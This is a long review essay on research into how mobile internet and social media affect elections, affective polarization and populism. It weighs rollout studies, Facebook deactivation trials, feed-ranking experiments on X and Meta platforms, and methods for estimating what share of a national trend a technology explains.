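Several studies found that the internet made elections more competitive outside the rich democracies. Guriev and colleagues cite research on Malaysia, where high-speed internet helped end a corrupt coalition's 40-year monopoly on power, and on South Africa, where mobile internet moved votes away from the ruling party. A study of Russia found that the spread of the social network VK made protests more likely but also increased support for the government.

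The most direct evidence on the quality of elections comes from Malawi. In 2019 the president won a second term in a vote so full of irregularities that the courts annulled it. Yeandle (2025), in *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies*, compared polling stations in areas that had just got 3G with those elsewhere. Both the ruling party's share of the vote and the number of irregularities fell where 3G had arrived. Interviews with opposition activists, voters and officials pointed to three possible reasons. The opposition campaigned and organized on social media, civic education reached more people, and election staff used WhatsApp to coordinate on polling day.

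The last of these does not involve persuasion or outrage, and a study of voters' attitudes alone would have missed it. The weak point is that all this evidence comes from one election. Phone companies also tend to connect better-off areas first, where polling stations may be better run. To account for this, Yeandle matched areas on their characteristics before 3G and adjusted for how complicated each polling station was to run, and the results held up.

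### Why a count of studies can mislead

These results fit the split between established and emerging democracies in the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues. But the review counted findings, and a count can get even the sign of the overall effect wrong. If eight studies find that a platform raises trust by 0.01 SD and two find that it lowers trust by 0.3 SD, the count favors the platform eight to two, even though the average effect is a fall in trust of about 0.05 SD.

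Counting studies also gives precise and imprecise ones equal weight. The German researchers found no effect on the far right in western villages and no effect on turnout in the east. A tally would record two null results, but one rules out all but a tiny gain and the other rules out hardly anything. If journals prefer striking results, studies that found no effect may go unpublished and never be counted.

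A harder problem is deciding what counts as harm. Lower trust in government is usually counted as bad for democracy. But in the 3G study, trust fell because people learned about real corruption, and it rose where there was little corruption to learn about. Researchers have to decide whether democracy is worse off when a Malawian stops trusting a government that cheats. The review's split between kinds of country may partly reflect such decisions. When a ruling party loses votes in Malaysia, it looks like progress, and when one loses votes to the far right in Austria, it looks like decline, although the technology may have had much the same effect in both places.

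The effect on incumbents is more consistent than the split suggests. In Europe, Malaysia, South Africa and Malawi, the internet reduced the ruling party's vote. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G reduced the vote for populists in office just as it did for other incumbents. So the same networks that help a populist win an election should also help voters remove one. Governments that censor the internet are the exception, since 3G had no effect on confidence in them. Together these findings suggest that an aspiring autocrat benefits from an open internet while seeking power, then closes it once in office. But the rollout studies tested these two steps in different countries, and nobody has shown the full sequence in one country.

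In a later article, *Mobile Broadband Accountability, Populism, and Misinformation*, Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025) conclude that mobile broadband has made governments more accountable, but has also strengthened populists, widened partisan divisions and spread misinformation, "weakening democratic institutions". Their studies support the claims about accountability and populists fairly well. The claim about institutions is harder to support with this method, because a rollout study compares regions of a country, and every region of Hungary has the same constitutional court. When a government packs that court, there is no unaffected region to compare with. Yeandle could measure damage to elections directly only because polling stations in one country differ in how honestly they are run.

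## Experiments that changed people's use of social media

Unlike rollout studies, randomized trials on users can separate the effects of Facebook from those of news sites, and the effects of a platform's ranking of posts from those of the people who write them. Researchers have paid people to quit a platform, reordered the posts in their feeds and chosen accounts for them to follow. Most of these changes moved affective polarization by a few hundredths of a standard deviation or by too little to detect. Some moved opinions about policy by more, and in a trial on X, switching the platform's algorithm on had effects that switching it off did not reverse.

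### Quitting Facebook before an American election

The best-known deactivation experiment appears in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues. They recruited 2,897 American Facebook users and paid some of them, chosen at random, to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They felt better and were less polarized, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a test of news knowledge.

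The fall in polarization was mainly in views on policy, where the gap between supporters of the two parties narrowed by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization, or hostility toward the other party, fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports Lewandowsky's view that social media polarizes people in mature democracies, but it is weaker evidence about hostility than its reputation suggests. The people who left also knew less about the news, and people who follow politics less closely may disagree about it less, so a month without newspapers might have had a similar effect.

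Two years later, Meta let outside academics run the experiment on a much larger scale. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone took a break, the two groups were less likely to drop out at different rates. The comparison covers the other five weeks, when the first group cut its daily use by about 83 percent relative to the second.

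Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.030 SD. Neither estimate was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested, though the Facebook estimate would have been barely significant without the adjustment (p = 0.049). Either way the effect is small, since the margins of error exclude a reduction of much more than 0.06 SD. For comparison, the researchers cite an average rise in American affective polarization of 0.021 SD a year since 1978.

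"The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election: A deactivation experiment" found no effect on disagreement about policy and could rule out one larger than 0.04 SD, well below the 0.10 SD effect in the 2018 trial. It suggests that people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that leaving one platform makes little difference. The two trials also asked about different issues, which may explain some of the gap.

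People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by about 0.1 SD, but they were also less likely to believe three false stories circulating at the time, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots. Leaving did not change their overall view of whether the election was legitimate, or of whether American elections in general were free of fraud. Facebook seems to have spread a false claim about the election without changing the average user's view of its legitimacy.

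The most politically important estimate was that people who left Facebook were slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but it just missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The difference is equivalent to 1.3 percent of Trump's voters switching to Biden, enough to change the result in a very close state. The effect may be real, but the experiment had eight main outcomes, and this could also be the one that chance moved furthest from zero.

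The 2020 trial is the best experimental evidence for Williams's view on hostility. It was large, it covered a bitter election, and it found that quitting Facebook had very little effect. It isn't conclusive, partly because of who took part. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about one in 500 entered the main sample. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users on several characteristics, but people who will give up Facebook for $150 may be the ones it affects least. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' objection also applies, since everyone else was still on Facebook.

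### Quitting in other countries

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial outside the United States. It studied 556 Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks fought a war in the 1990s. A randomly chosen group deactivated their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the day that commemorates the genocide at Srebrenica. Those who left Facebook felt less warmly toward other ethnic groups than those who stayed, although the researchers had publicly registered the opposite prediction.

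The effect came mostly from people who lived among their own ethnic group. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they heard from ordinary people on the other side, and a week without it left them to rely on relatives, neighbors and official speeches. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after their prediction had failed, and splitting a sample in enough ways can turn up, by chance, a group that seems to explain a surprising result.

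Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, therefore repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Leaving Facebook had no detectable effect on ethnic attitudes overall. As in Bosnia, the effect depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline networks were, but only among participants recruited in 2021. Together, the two trials give some support to the view that the internet's effects depend on the setting. They are also evidence against a general rule that time on Facebook makes people more hostile, though neither trial was large enough to rule out a small effect of that kind.

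Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, ran a similar trial with 2,246 people during the French presidential election of 2022. People who agreed to leave Facebook for 80 euros felt a little better and knew less about politics, but were no more or less polarized. Messages advising half of them to check facts, stay civil and read a range of sources had little effect.

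This null result is weaker than the American one. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, so it could easily have missed one as small as the 0.06 SD fall in 2018. Many participants may also have kept using Facebook. The survey firm checked their accounts and sent reminders, but just over a third said partway through that they had stopped looking at Facebook entirely.

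WhatsApp is a useful comparison because people see what friends and groups send them, not posts chosen by an algorithm. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports three trials, in Brazil, India and South Africa, that paid people either to avoid photos, videos and other media on WhatsApp or to use it for no more than ten minutes a day. In the four weeks before an election, participants saw much less misinformation and fewer uncivil arguments, but they kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes did not change. If misinformation were highly persuasive, seeing less of it for a month should have had some effect on attitudes, so this result also favors Williams.

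These trials differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which features of a country matter. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to run the same experiment in 23 countries. More than 8,000 people are to take part, with the treatment group cutting its social media use for two weeks. The researchers have said in advance that they will test whether the effect depends on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. The view that the internet's effects depend on the setting has not had a test of this kind.

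*Nature* has accepted the study in principle before seeing any results, so null findings will not prevent its publication. The team scheduled data collection to run throughout 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. It has also withheld the results of pilot trials in three countries so that academics and members of the public can predict the outcome first.

### The 2020 trials of Facebook's feed

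People who quit a platform lose access to everything on it, but critics of social media usually blame the algorithmic feed in particular, where the platform selects and orders posts for each user. As part of the collaboration with Meta, academics also ran three trials that changed the feed for about three months around the 2020 election.

- In the first, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow with the newest first.
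- In the second, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of some Facebook users.
- In the third, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the number of posts that Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side by about a third.

All three trials changed what people saw. Users with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts. Users without reshares saw far less political news, and users who got fewer posts from their own side saw less uncivil language. But none of the trials found an effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later large experiment, describes these findings as "robust null effects".

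These results are a problem for Haidt's argument, since removing reshares for three months did not make people less hostile. They are less relevant to his account of fear inside institutions, but they are strong evidence against the popular idea that algorithms radicalize users by surrounding them with views they already hold.

The dispute over these trials is about how the algorithm was working during the experiment. Around election day, Meta took emergency measures to make unreliable news less visible on Facebook. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science*, which had published the trial of chronological feeds, that these measures fell in the middle of the study period. They showed that Facebook users' exposure to untrustworthy news dropped at the time. The trial had therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that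 showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

The objection is strongest against the trial's finding that people with a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. It is weaker against the finding about attitudes, because the emergency measures covered only part of the period and the two feeds still differed greatly in how much politics they contained. If the ordinary algorithm is more harmful than the one Meta ran that November, the trial would have understated its effect, but nobody knows by how much. The objection largely doesn't apply to the deactivation trial, because its participants could return to Facebook the day after the election.

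Some critics also doubted that research with Meta could be independent. Allcott and colleagues report that the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from the company, and registered their plans before they had the data, and that Meta could not block publication. But Meta employees were among the researchers, and Meta kept control of the platform. Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the project, thought the research was sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission". As the dispute over the emergency measures shows, a company can change the conditions of an experiment even if it doesn't control the analysis or publication.

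### Moving hostile posts up and down

By 2024, researchers could change a feed without the platform's permission. A browser extension can intercept posts before they appear, have a language model score them, and reorder them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used such an extension with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer before the presidential election.

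The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days of normal use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the user's own politics.

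By the end of the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party's supporters than their comparison group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but this had faded by the final survey. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

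The researchers compare these shifts to about three years of change in American hostility. That comparison makes the shifts sound more certain than they are, because the margin of error on the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The result is convincing because moving the posts in opposite directions had opposite effects. It is good evidence against Williams's view that social media mainly reveals what people already feel. It also suggests why the Meta trials found nothing. Those trials changed the order or source of posts in general, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to make people angry, for users who already saw a fair amount of politics.

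A week is short, and people may get used to a new feed. Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. They held a competition for ideas, added two of their own and tested five feeds:

- one that moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- one that did the same and also moved down insults and outrage;
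- one that replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value;
- one that replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes of the parties;
- one that inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

In a pooled estimate, the new feeds reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. All five estimates were in the same direction, but only those for the feed that added news (0.044 SD) and the feed that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones (0.042 SD) were statistically significant on their own. The gap narrowed partly because people became cooler toward their own party, which is not what most people mean when they hope for less polarization.

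The redesigned feeds seem to have made people like their opponents slightly better, but the other results were mostly null. The feeds had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how many opponents support it. The last result matters because correcting false beliefs about the other side was among the few things that made people more democratic in the trials of Voelkel and colleagues.

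Leaving Facebook in 2020 lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, which Allcott and colleagues called close to zero. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 SD and concluded, in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that polarization can be reduced. Both descriptions are defensible because the teams asked different questions. Allcott and colleagues asked whether Facebook was a major cause of hostility, and such a small effect suggests that it wasn't. Stray and colleagues asked whether a platform could do some good without losing much engagement, and a reduction of 0.03 SD for every user, for as long as the feed runs, might be worth having.

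Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted their feeds, because the trial could not change what people saw on their phones, less polarized users might share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently if calm posts spread further. These reasons are reasonable, but the trial did not test them. Platforms would seem to lose little usage by adopting the feeds. Compared with people on the normal feeds, participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds a day more on X. That supports the argument by Lewandowsky and others for testing remedies before the science is settled, even though the size of the effect supports Williams's view.

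### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Almost everyone in the Meta trials had used an algorithmic feed for years before researchers took it away. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) included people who had not. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. That summer, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned tab for seven weeks. About a quarter of them had previously chosen the chronological tab, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off and the rest stayed on the tab they already used.

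The table shows how those who switched compared with those who started on the same tab and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 users) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 SD to the right | No detectable change |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 points | No detectable change |
| Calls criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | No detectable change |
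| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | No detectable change |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | No detectable change |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The null result in the column for switching off is precise enough to rule out a full reversal of the effect of switching the algorithm on. A full reversal would have moved views 0.12 SD to the left, but the estimate was 0.017 SD to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.045 SD either way. The null results on polarization are informative too, but they can't rule out effects as small as the 0.03 SD that Stray and colleagues found.

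Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry in three steps. First, the algorithm changes what people see. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and 27 percent more from political activists, along with more conservative posts. Second, people follow some of the accounts it shows them, and those who had just switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists. Third, they keep following those accounts after they turn the algorithm off. Since a chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows, they still see the activists the algorithm introduced.

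The researchers tested the last step by looking at what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the trial. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than among people who had never switched it on, an increase of 60 percent. Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the claim that its effects persist is an inference from these feeds. The inference is reasonable, but the feed data come from only 599 people.

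Following new conservative accounts probably explains only part of the effect. The share of people following any conservative account rose by about 4 points, while the share with a negative view of Zelensky rose by more than 7. Some people must have changed their minds because they saw posts from accounts they didn't follow, or because accounts they already followed appeared more often. The mix of posts also changed only modestly. Conservative posts rose from about 15 to 17 percent of the feed, and liberal posts still outnumbered them by nearly two to one.

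The asymmetry might also arise because the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological tab were older, whiter, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that something they didn't measure, such as a desire to control one's own feed, could make people both pick the chronological tab and react more strongly to losing it. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 people, so the true effect could be a third as large.

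Of the four views, this result best supports that of Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who warned that removing a cause may not undo its effect. In this trial, removing the cause apparently did not. The result also makes the null findings from Meta's chronological feed less reassuring, because its users had already spent years following pages and groups. The comparison isn't exact, since many people's Facebook feeds are full of friends and relatives they didn't find through an algorithm. Followed accounts also can't explain why leaving Facebook entirely changed people's attitudes so little in 2020, because people who leave stop seeing those accounts too. A lasting effect could explain that result only if the opinions themselves persisted.

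The result supports Haidt and Lewandowsky less than it first appears to. It shows that an algorithm can move political opinions in seven weeks, but not that it makes partisans more hostile, which both of them stress. Opinions moved mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. Manacorda and colleagues found a similar pattern in Europe, where mobile internet mostly hardened existing views. Williams would expect people to respond to messages they already half agreed with, though he would probably not have expected a change of settings to produce that response.

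### Choosing whom people follow

If the accounts people follow cause the effect, getting people to follow new accounts should change their opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators. Some creators posted mainly about politics, while others made videos about everyday subjects and occasionally raised issues such as climate change. To get people to watch, the researchers offered one group $20 every two weeks for correctly answering a quiz about the creators.

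Among people who received the quiz payments, policy views moved about 0.1 SD to the left relative to people who followed nonpolitical creators. They also became more favorable to the Democrats, and some kept watching the creators after the payments stopped. Creators who rarely mentioned politics influenced policy views about as much as full-time commentators did, with far fewer political videos, and their followers trusted them more. The effect is close in size to the one Gauthier and colleagues found in the opposite direction, which makes their explanation more believable. But people who are paid to watch a creator closely are not quite like people who come across one in a feed.

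Participants who followed the nonpolitical creators, meanwhile, became more conservative. The researchers think this happened because the quizzes led participants to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing especially well there. If so, the political direction of a platform's influence depends on which side's content is getting more attention at the time. That could explain why X's algorithm moved users to the right in 2023, while Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz found that Twitter, whose users were then mostly liberal, reduced Trump's vote in 2016 and 2020.

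## How much of a national trend an experiment can explain

Leaving Facebook before the 2020 election lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, and American polarization had risen by 1.08 SD since 1978. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that Facebook explains about 3 percent of the rise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such figures are probably too low, for four reasons.

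### Why a small effect on users could be a large effect on a society

Some outcomes depend on how people affect one another. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the faces of friends who had already clicked it. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with about 613,000 who saw no message, using public records of who had voted. The message raised a user's chance of voting by 0.39 percentage points. A version without the friends' faces had no detectable effect on voting.

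The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes among users the researchers could match to voting records. But 98 percent of users had seen it, so people in the comparison group had friends who had seen it too, and comparing the two groups leaves out the effect both received through friends. To estimate that effect, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who saw the message with the friends of people who did not. Each close friend who saw it made a user about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, and the average user had about ten close friends. This added roughly 280,000 votes, so the total effect was nearly six times the direct one.

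That ratio is rough, because the margin of error on the direct effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017), and Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the findings held.

Their example of hysteresis is Duolingo, a language-learning app. If researchers asked long-time users to stop for a week and then tested their Spanish, the users would speak about as well as before, but nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Hostility learned on Facebook might outlast a break in the same way.

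Feedback loops arise when two things keep changing each other. YouTube recommends videos based on what a user has watched, the recommendations change what she likes, and the system then learns from her new tastes. Measuring her choices once can't show how much of her taste came from the recommendations. Feedback can also make short trials misleading. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear, so a two-week trial could suggest that quitting does more harm than good.

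Spillover can weaken a trial by giving the treated group some of what the researchers meant to remove. In the 2020 trial of chronological feeds, participants' friends still used the algorithm and reshared what it showed them, so participants still saw some of the posts it had chosen. Social media companies have known about this problem for decades. When they test their own products, they can assign whole clusters of connected users to the same version, but the academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 trial assigned people individually.

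### Why the small estimates may still be right

Interactions can also reduce an effect, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example in which trials probably overstated one. Community Notes lets users of X attach fact-checks to misleading posts. Trials suggested the notes had a large effect, but a model based on data from the 2020 election predicted they would barely change how much misinformation people saw, because influential accounts would spread it before the notes appeared. Later observation confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement much.

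The argument from hysteresis also risks becoming impossible to refute, because its proponents can count a trial that finds increased hostility as evidence of harm and explain a trial that finds nothing by saying the harm happened earlier and persists. A platform may have an effect that no feasible trial can detect, but that effect could either raise or lower hostility. Researchers can test for hysteresis by studying people who are new to the technology, as Gauthier and colleagues did when they switched on X's algorithm for users who had avoided it.

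Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite that trial as a clear illustration that an algorithm's effects on "political opinions and polarization" are probably asymmetrical. But the trial found the asymmetry only in opinions on policy, so it can't help explain away the null results on hostility.

Rollout studies already capture some spillover between neighbors. In the voting experiment, nearly all the influence on voting passed between close friends, who are more likely to see each other in person. If that holds more generally, counting votes by district would include most pairs of friends who influence each other.

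The effects in the European rollout study are also large enough to matter without a very large hidden multiplier. Guriev and colleagues calculated that 3G's persuasion rate for the message "vote for a populist party" was at most 10.7 percent. This figure assumes the message reached only people with mobile internet, and any spillover to other people would lower it.

### The same dispute about teenagers

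The debate over teenagers' mental health has the same structure. Depression and self-harm among American teenagers have risen since about 2012, and Haidt and others blame smartphones and social media. Critics reply that people who quit social media in trials feel only slightly better. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that a small effect in the trials is compatible with a large effect on a generation, because the two claims concern different events.

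Quitting social media may not undo the effects of joining it. In Felton's example, Alice has used social media heavily for two years and now habitually compares herself with others. Three weeks off may not cure her of the habit, though Bill, who has never used social media, might acquire it within three weeks of joining. A typical trial compares long-time users who stop for a few weeks with long-time users who don't, but the theory concerns the difference between a 16-year-old with two years of use and one with none.

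Felton distinguishes a local change, in which one person quits, from a global change, in which everyone does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice would score 20 on a depression scale if nobody at her school quit, 19 if only she quit, and 14 if the whole school quit. The local effect is a 1-point drop and the global effect is a 6-point drop. Felton compares quitting alone to giving up cigarettes in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers.

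Other people's use could still hurt Alice. Her friends might show posts to her on their phones, or pass on their low moods. If they make all their plans online, quitting may leave her out, which wouldn't happen if everyone quit. News outlets may also publish gloomier stories because people share them more, and she would read those stories even without an account.

Most of these have a political counterpart. For example, newspapers that want their articles shared on social media may cover politics more angrily for all their readers. The parallel is weakest for isolation, because a teenager who feels left out may become sad but has no obvious reason to become more hostile to a political party.

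Felton's argument removes an objection to the theory but doesn't show that the theory is true. We would also expect small trial effects if social media had little to do with the decline. Felton doesn't endorse the theory outright and thinks economic troubles have plausibly played a part. Felton also notes that some social adaptation may help teenagers, for example if widespread use pressures companies to remove harmful content.

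### Turning an effect into a share

To estimate how much of a trend a technology explains, researchers have to combine the size of its effect with how far the technology spread:

attributable share = (effect per unit of exposure × change in exposure) ÷ observed change

The voting message provides a simple case. Exposure went from nobody to nearly every American adult on Facebook that day, and the message produced about 340,000 votes in total, or 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. Turnout in 2010 was 0.6 points higher than in the previous midterm elections, so the message accounts for nearly a quarter of the increase. With only the 60,000 direct votes, the share would be about 4 percent. The choice between the direct and the total effect therefore makes a sixfold difference. (Turnout had risen by 0.9 points between 2002 and 2006 without any message, so the increase hardly needed Facebook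 to explain it.)

For American polarization, a reasonable starting point is the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, in which redesigned feeds narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Boxell and colleagues found that this gap grew by 28.9 degrees between 1978 and 2020. If ordinary feeds had widened the gap by 1.5 degrees for each user, and the share of adults using them had risen from zero to 100 percent, they would account for 1.5 ÷ 28.9, or about 5 percent, of the growth. If only 70 percent of adults used them, the figure would be under 4 percent.

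The true figure could be below 5 percent, because a remedy can be stronger than the harm it is meant to undo. Aspirin, for example, can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The feeds in the trial added credible news or calmer posts, which may have reduced hostility that people had picked up from cable television. If so, the ordinary feed could have added less than 1.5 degrees, or nothing. Interactions between users might also dampen the effect once everyone had the same feed.

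Social media could explain more of the rise than the trial's result suggests, because the trial changed feeds only on computers and only for the participants, who had mostly spent years on the platforms already. For social media to explain half of the rise, its effect on the whole society would have to be nearly ten times the effect in the trial. If hostility spread between friends as readily as the voting message did, the total effect would be about 8.5 degrees, or 29 percent of the rise. Nobody has measured how much hostility spreads between friends, and I know of no reason why it should spread as much as the voting message did.

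The result also depends on the period chosen. The gap grew by about 10 degrees between 2016 and 2020 alone, so the formula would give 15 percent (1.5 divided by 10) if exposure had risen by 100 points over those years. Exposure rose by much less because most users had joined before 2016, so the correct result would be much lower.

### Mobile internet and Europe's populist vote

The estimated effect is larger in Europe. Populists gained an estimated 6.1 percentage points of the vote from the rise in 3G coverage from 37 to 90 percent, or about 0.115 points for each point of coverage.

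The observed change is harder to establish. According to a Guardian analysis of 31 European countries, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Persuasive populism enters the mainstream*, populist parties won 7 percent of the vote in 1998 and about a quarter two decades later, a rise of about 18 points. The 3G estimate covers only the second of those decades, so the share of the rise that 3G explains depends on what one assumes about the first.

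| Assumption | Points due to 3G | Observed rise | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G had no effect before 2008 | 6.1 | 18 | 34% |
| The same, as a share of registered voters, with turnout of two thirds | 2.5 | 12 | 21% |
| Half of the rise came in the 3G decade | 6.1 | 9 | 68% |
| 3G had the same effect per point of coverage from the start | 10.4 | 18 | 58% |

The last row is the least believable because 3G networks reached many places before people had phones that made much use of them. The third row correctly compares the same ten years on both sides, but its 9 points are a guess that assumes a steady rise. The second row may be the best guide to how many people changed their behavior, since some of the populists' gain came from other voters staying home.

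The result also depends on how populism is defined. Guriev (2024) favors a broad definition because every added criterion shortens the list of parties. Quartz reported figures for authoritarian populists only, whose vote share rose from 10.6 percent in 1980 to 18.4 percent in 2017. Dividing 6.1 by that 7.8-point rise, which gives 78 percent, would be meaningless because the two figures cover different parties.

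The true shares could also be lower or higher than these. If the debt crisis rather than 3G produced the gains on the left, 3G accounts for only the 4.6 points for right-wing populists, and the share in the first row falls to 26 percent. But the method leaves out any effect that mobile internet had on every district at once, so the true share could also be higher. The range is still far above the 5 percent for American polarization, and it is close to Manacorda and colleagues' estimate that mobile internet explains a third to a half of the growth of right-wing communitarian parties. On this evidence, mobile internet was a substantial cause of the rise of European populism, though probably not the main one.

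Mobile broadband may explain most of one national political trend in the United States, the shrinking advantage of incumbents in Congress. Members used to win about 10 points more of the vote because they already held the seat, and since the late 2000s this advantage has fallen to about 3 points. Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Broadband and the Decline of Incumbency Advantage*, conclude that mobile broadband was the primary driver. They find that voters learned more about both candidates and disapproved more of the incumbent, and that challengers raised more money. But a smaller incumbency advantage makes elections more competitive, so this trend is poor evidence that the internet damaged democracy.

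### Why shares need not add up to 100 percent

Attributable shares can add up to more than 100 percent, so if mobile internet's share is 34 percent, the share for everything else can be larger than 66 percent. Suppose the populist vote in a region rose by 10 points. Factory closures alone would have added 2 points, and so would mobile internet alone, but together they added 10 because angry workers found a party online that spoke for them. Removing just one of them would have reduced the rise to 2 points, so each has a share of 80 percent, for a total of 160 percent.

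The shares of a trend explained by different causes can add up to less than 100 percent. If a newspaper and Facebook both report the same scandal, removing either report changes nothing because voters still hear about it from the other. Each has a share of zero, even though voters would not have heard about the scandal if neither had reported it. One cause's share can exceed 100 percent when another cause has the opposite effect. If the internet raised hostility by 10 degrees and a popular coalition government lowered it by 5, the observed rise is 5 degrees and the internet's share is 200 percent.

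This interaction affects the dispute between Fukuyama and the skeptics. In the invented region, Fukuyama could correctly say that there would have been almost no populist surge without the internet, and an economist could correctly say the same about the closures. Manacorda and colleagues found some evidence of such an interaction in Europe, where mobile internet helped communitarian parties more in places with high unemployment. Interactions also mean that an estimate from one period may not hold in another. For example, the effect of 3G measured during a debt crisis includes any extra effect the crisis had on people because they had just got 3G.

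Felton knows of no formal method for attributing a trend across a whole population to one cause. There are methods for attributing single events, such as a particular person's death, but one of them assumes that the cause never has the opposite effect on anyone. That assumption would be hard to defend in politics. Leaving Facebook made people in Bosnia colder toward other ethnic groups, while in the United States it made people, if anything, less hostile.

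### What larger trials could show

Researchers could measure more of the total effect by assigning whole groups to a treatment. If all the users in a town, or a whole network of friends, left a platform together, a participant's friends would no longer pass on what she had missed. Researchers have already run group experiments on Reddit communities and municipalities. Dividing the effect of quitting as a group by the effect of quitting alone would give the missing multiplier.

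Such trials need many groups, because people in the same town resemble one another. In the earlier invented trial, 1,600 Facebook users gave a margin of error of about 2.5 degrees. Suppose researchers instead drew those 1,600 people from 40 towns and randomly chose which towns would leave Facebook. If 5 percent of the variation in hostility lay between towns, the margin would grow to about 4.2 degrees. Researchers would need more than 300 towns to reduce it to 1.5 degrees, the size of the effect Stray and colleagues found.

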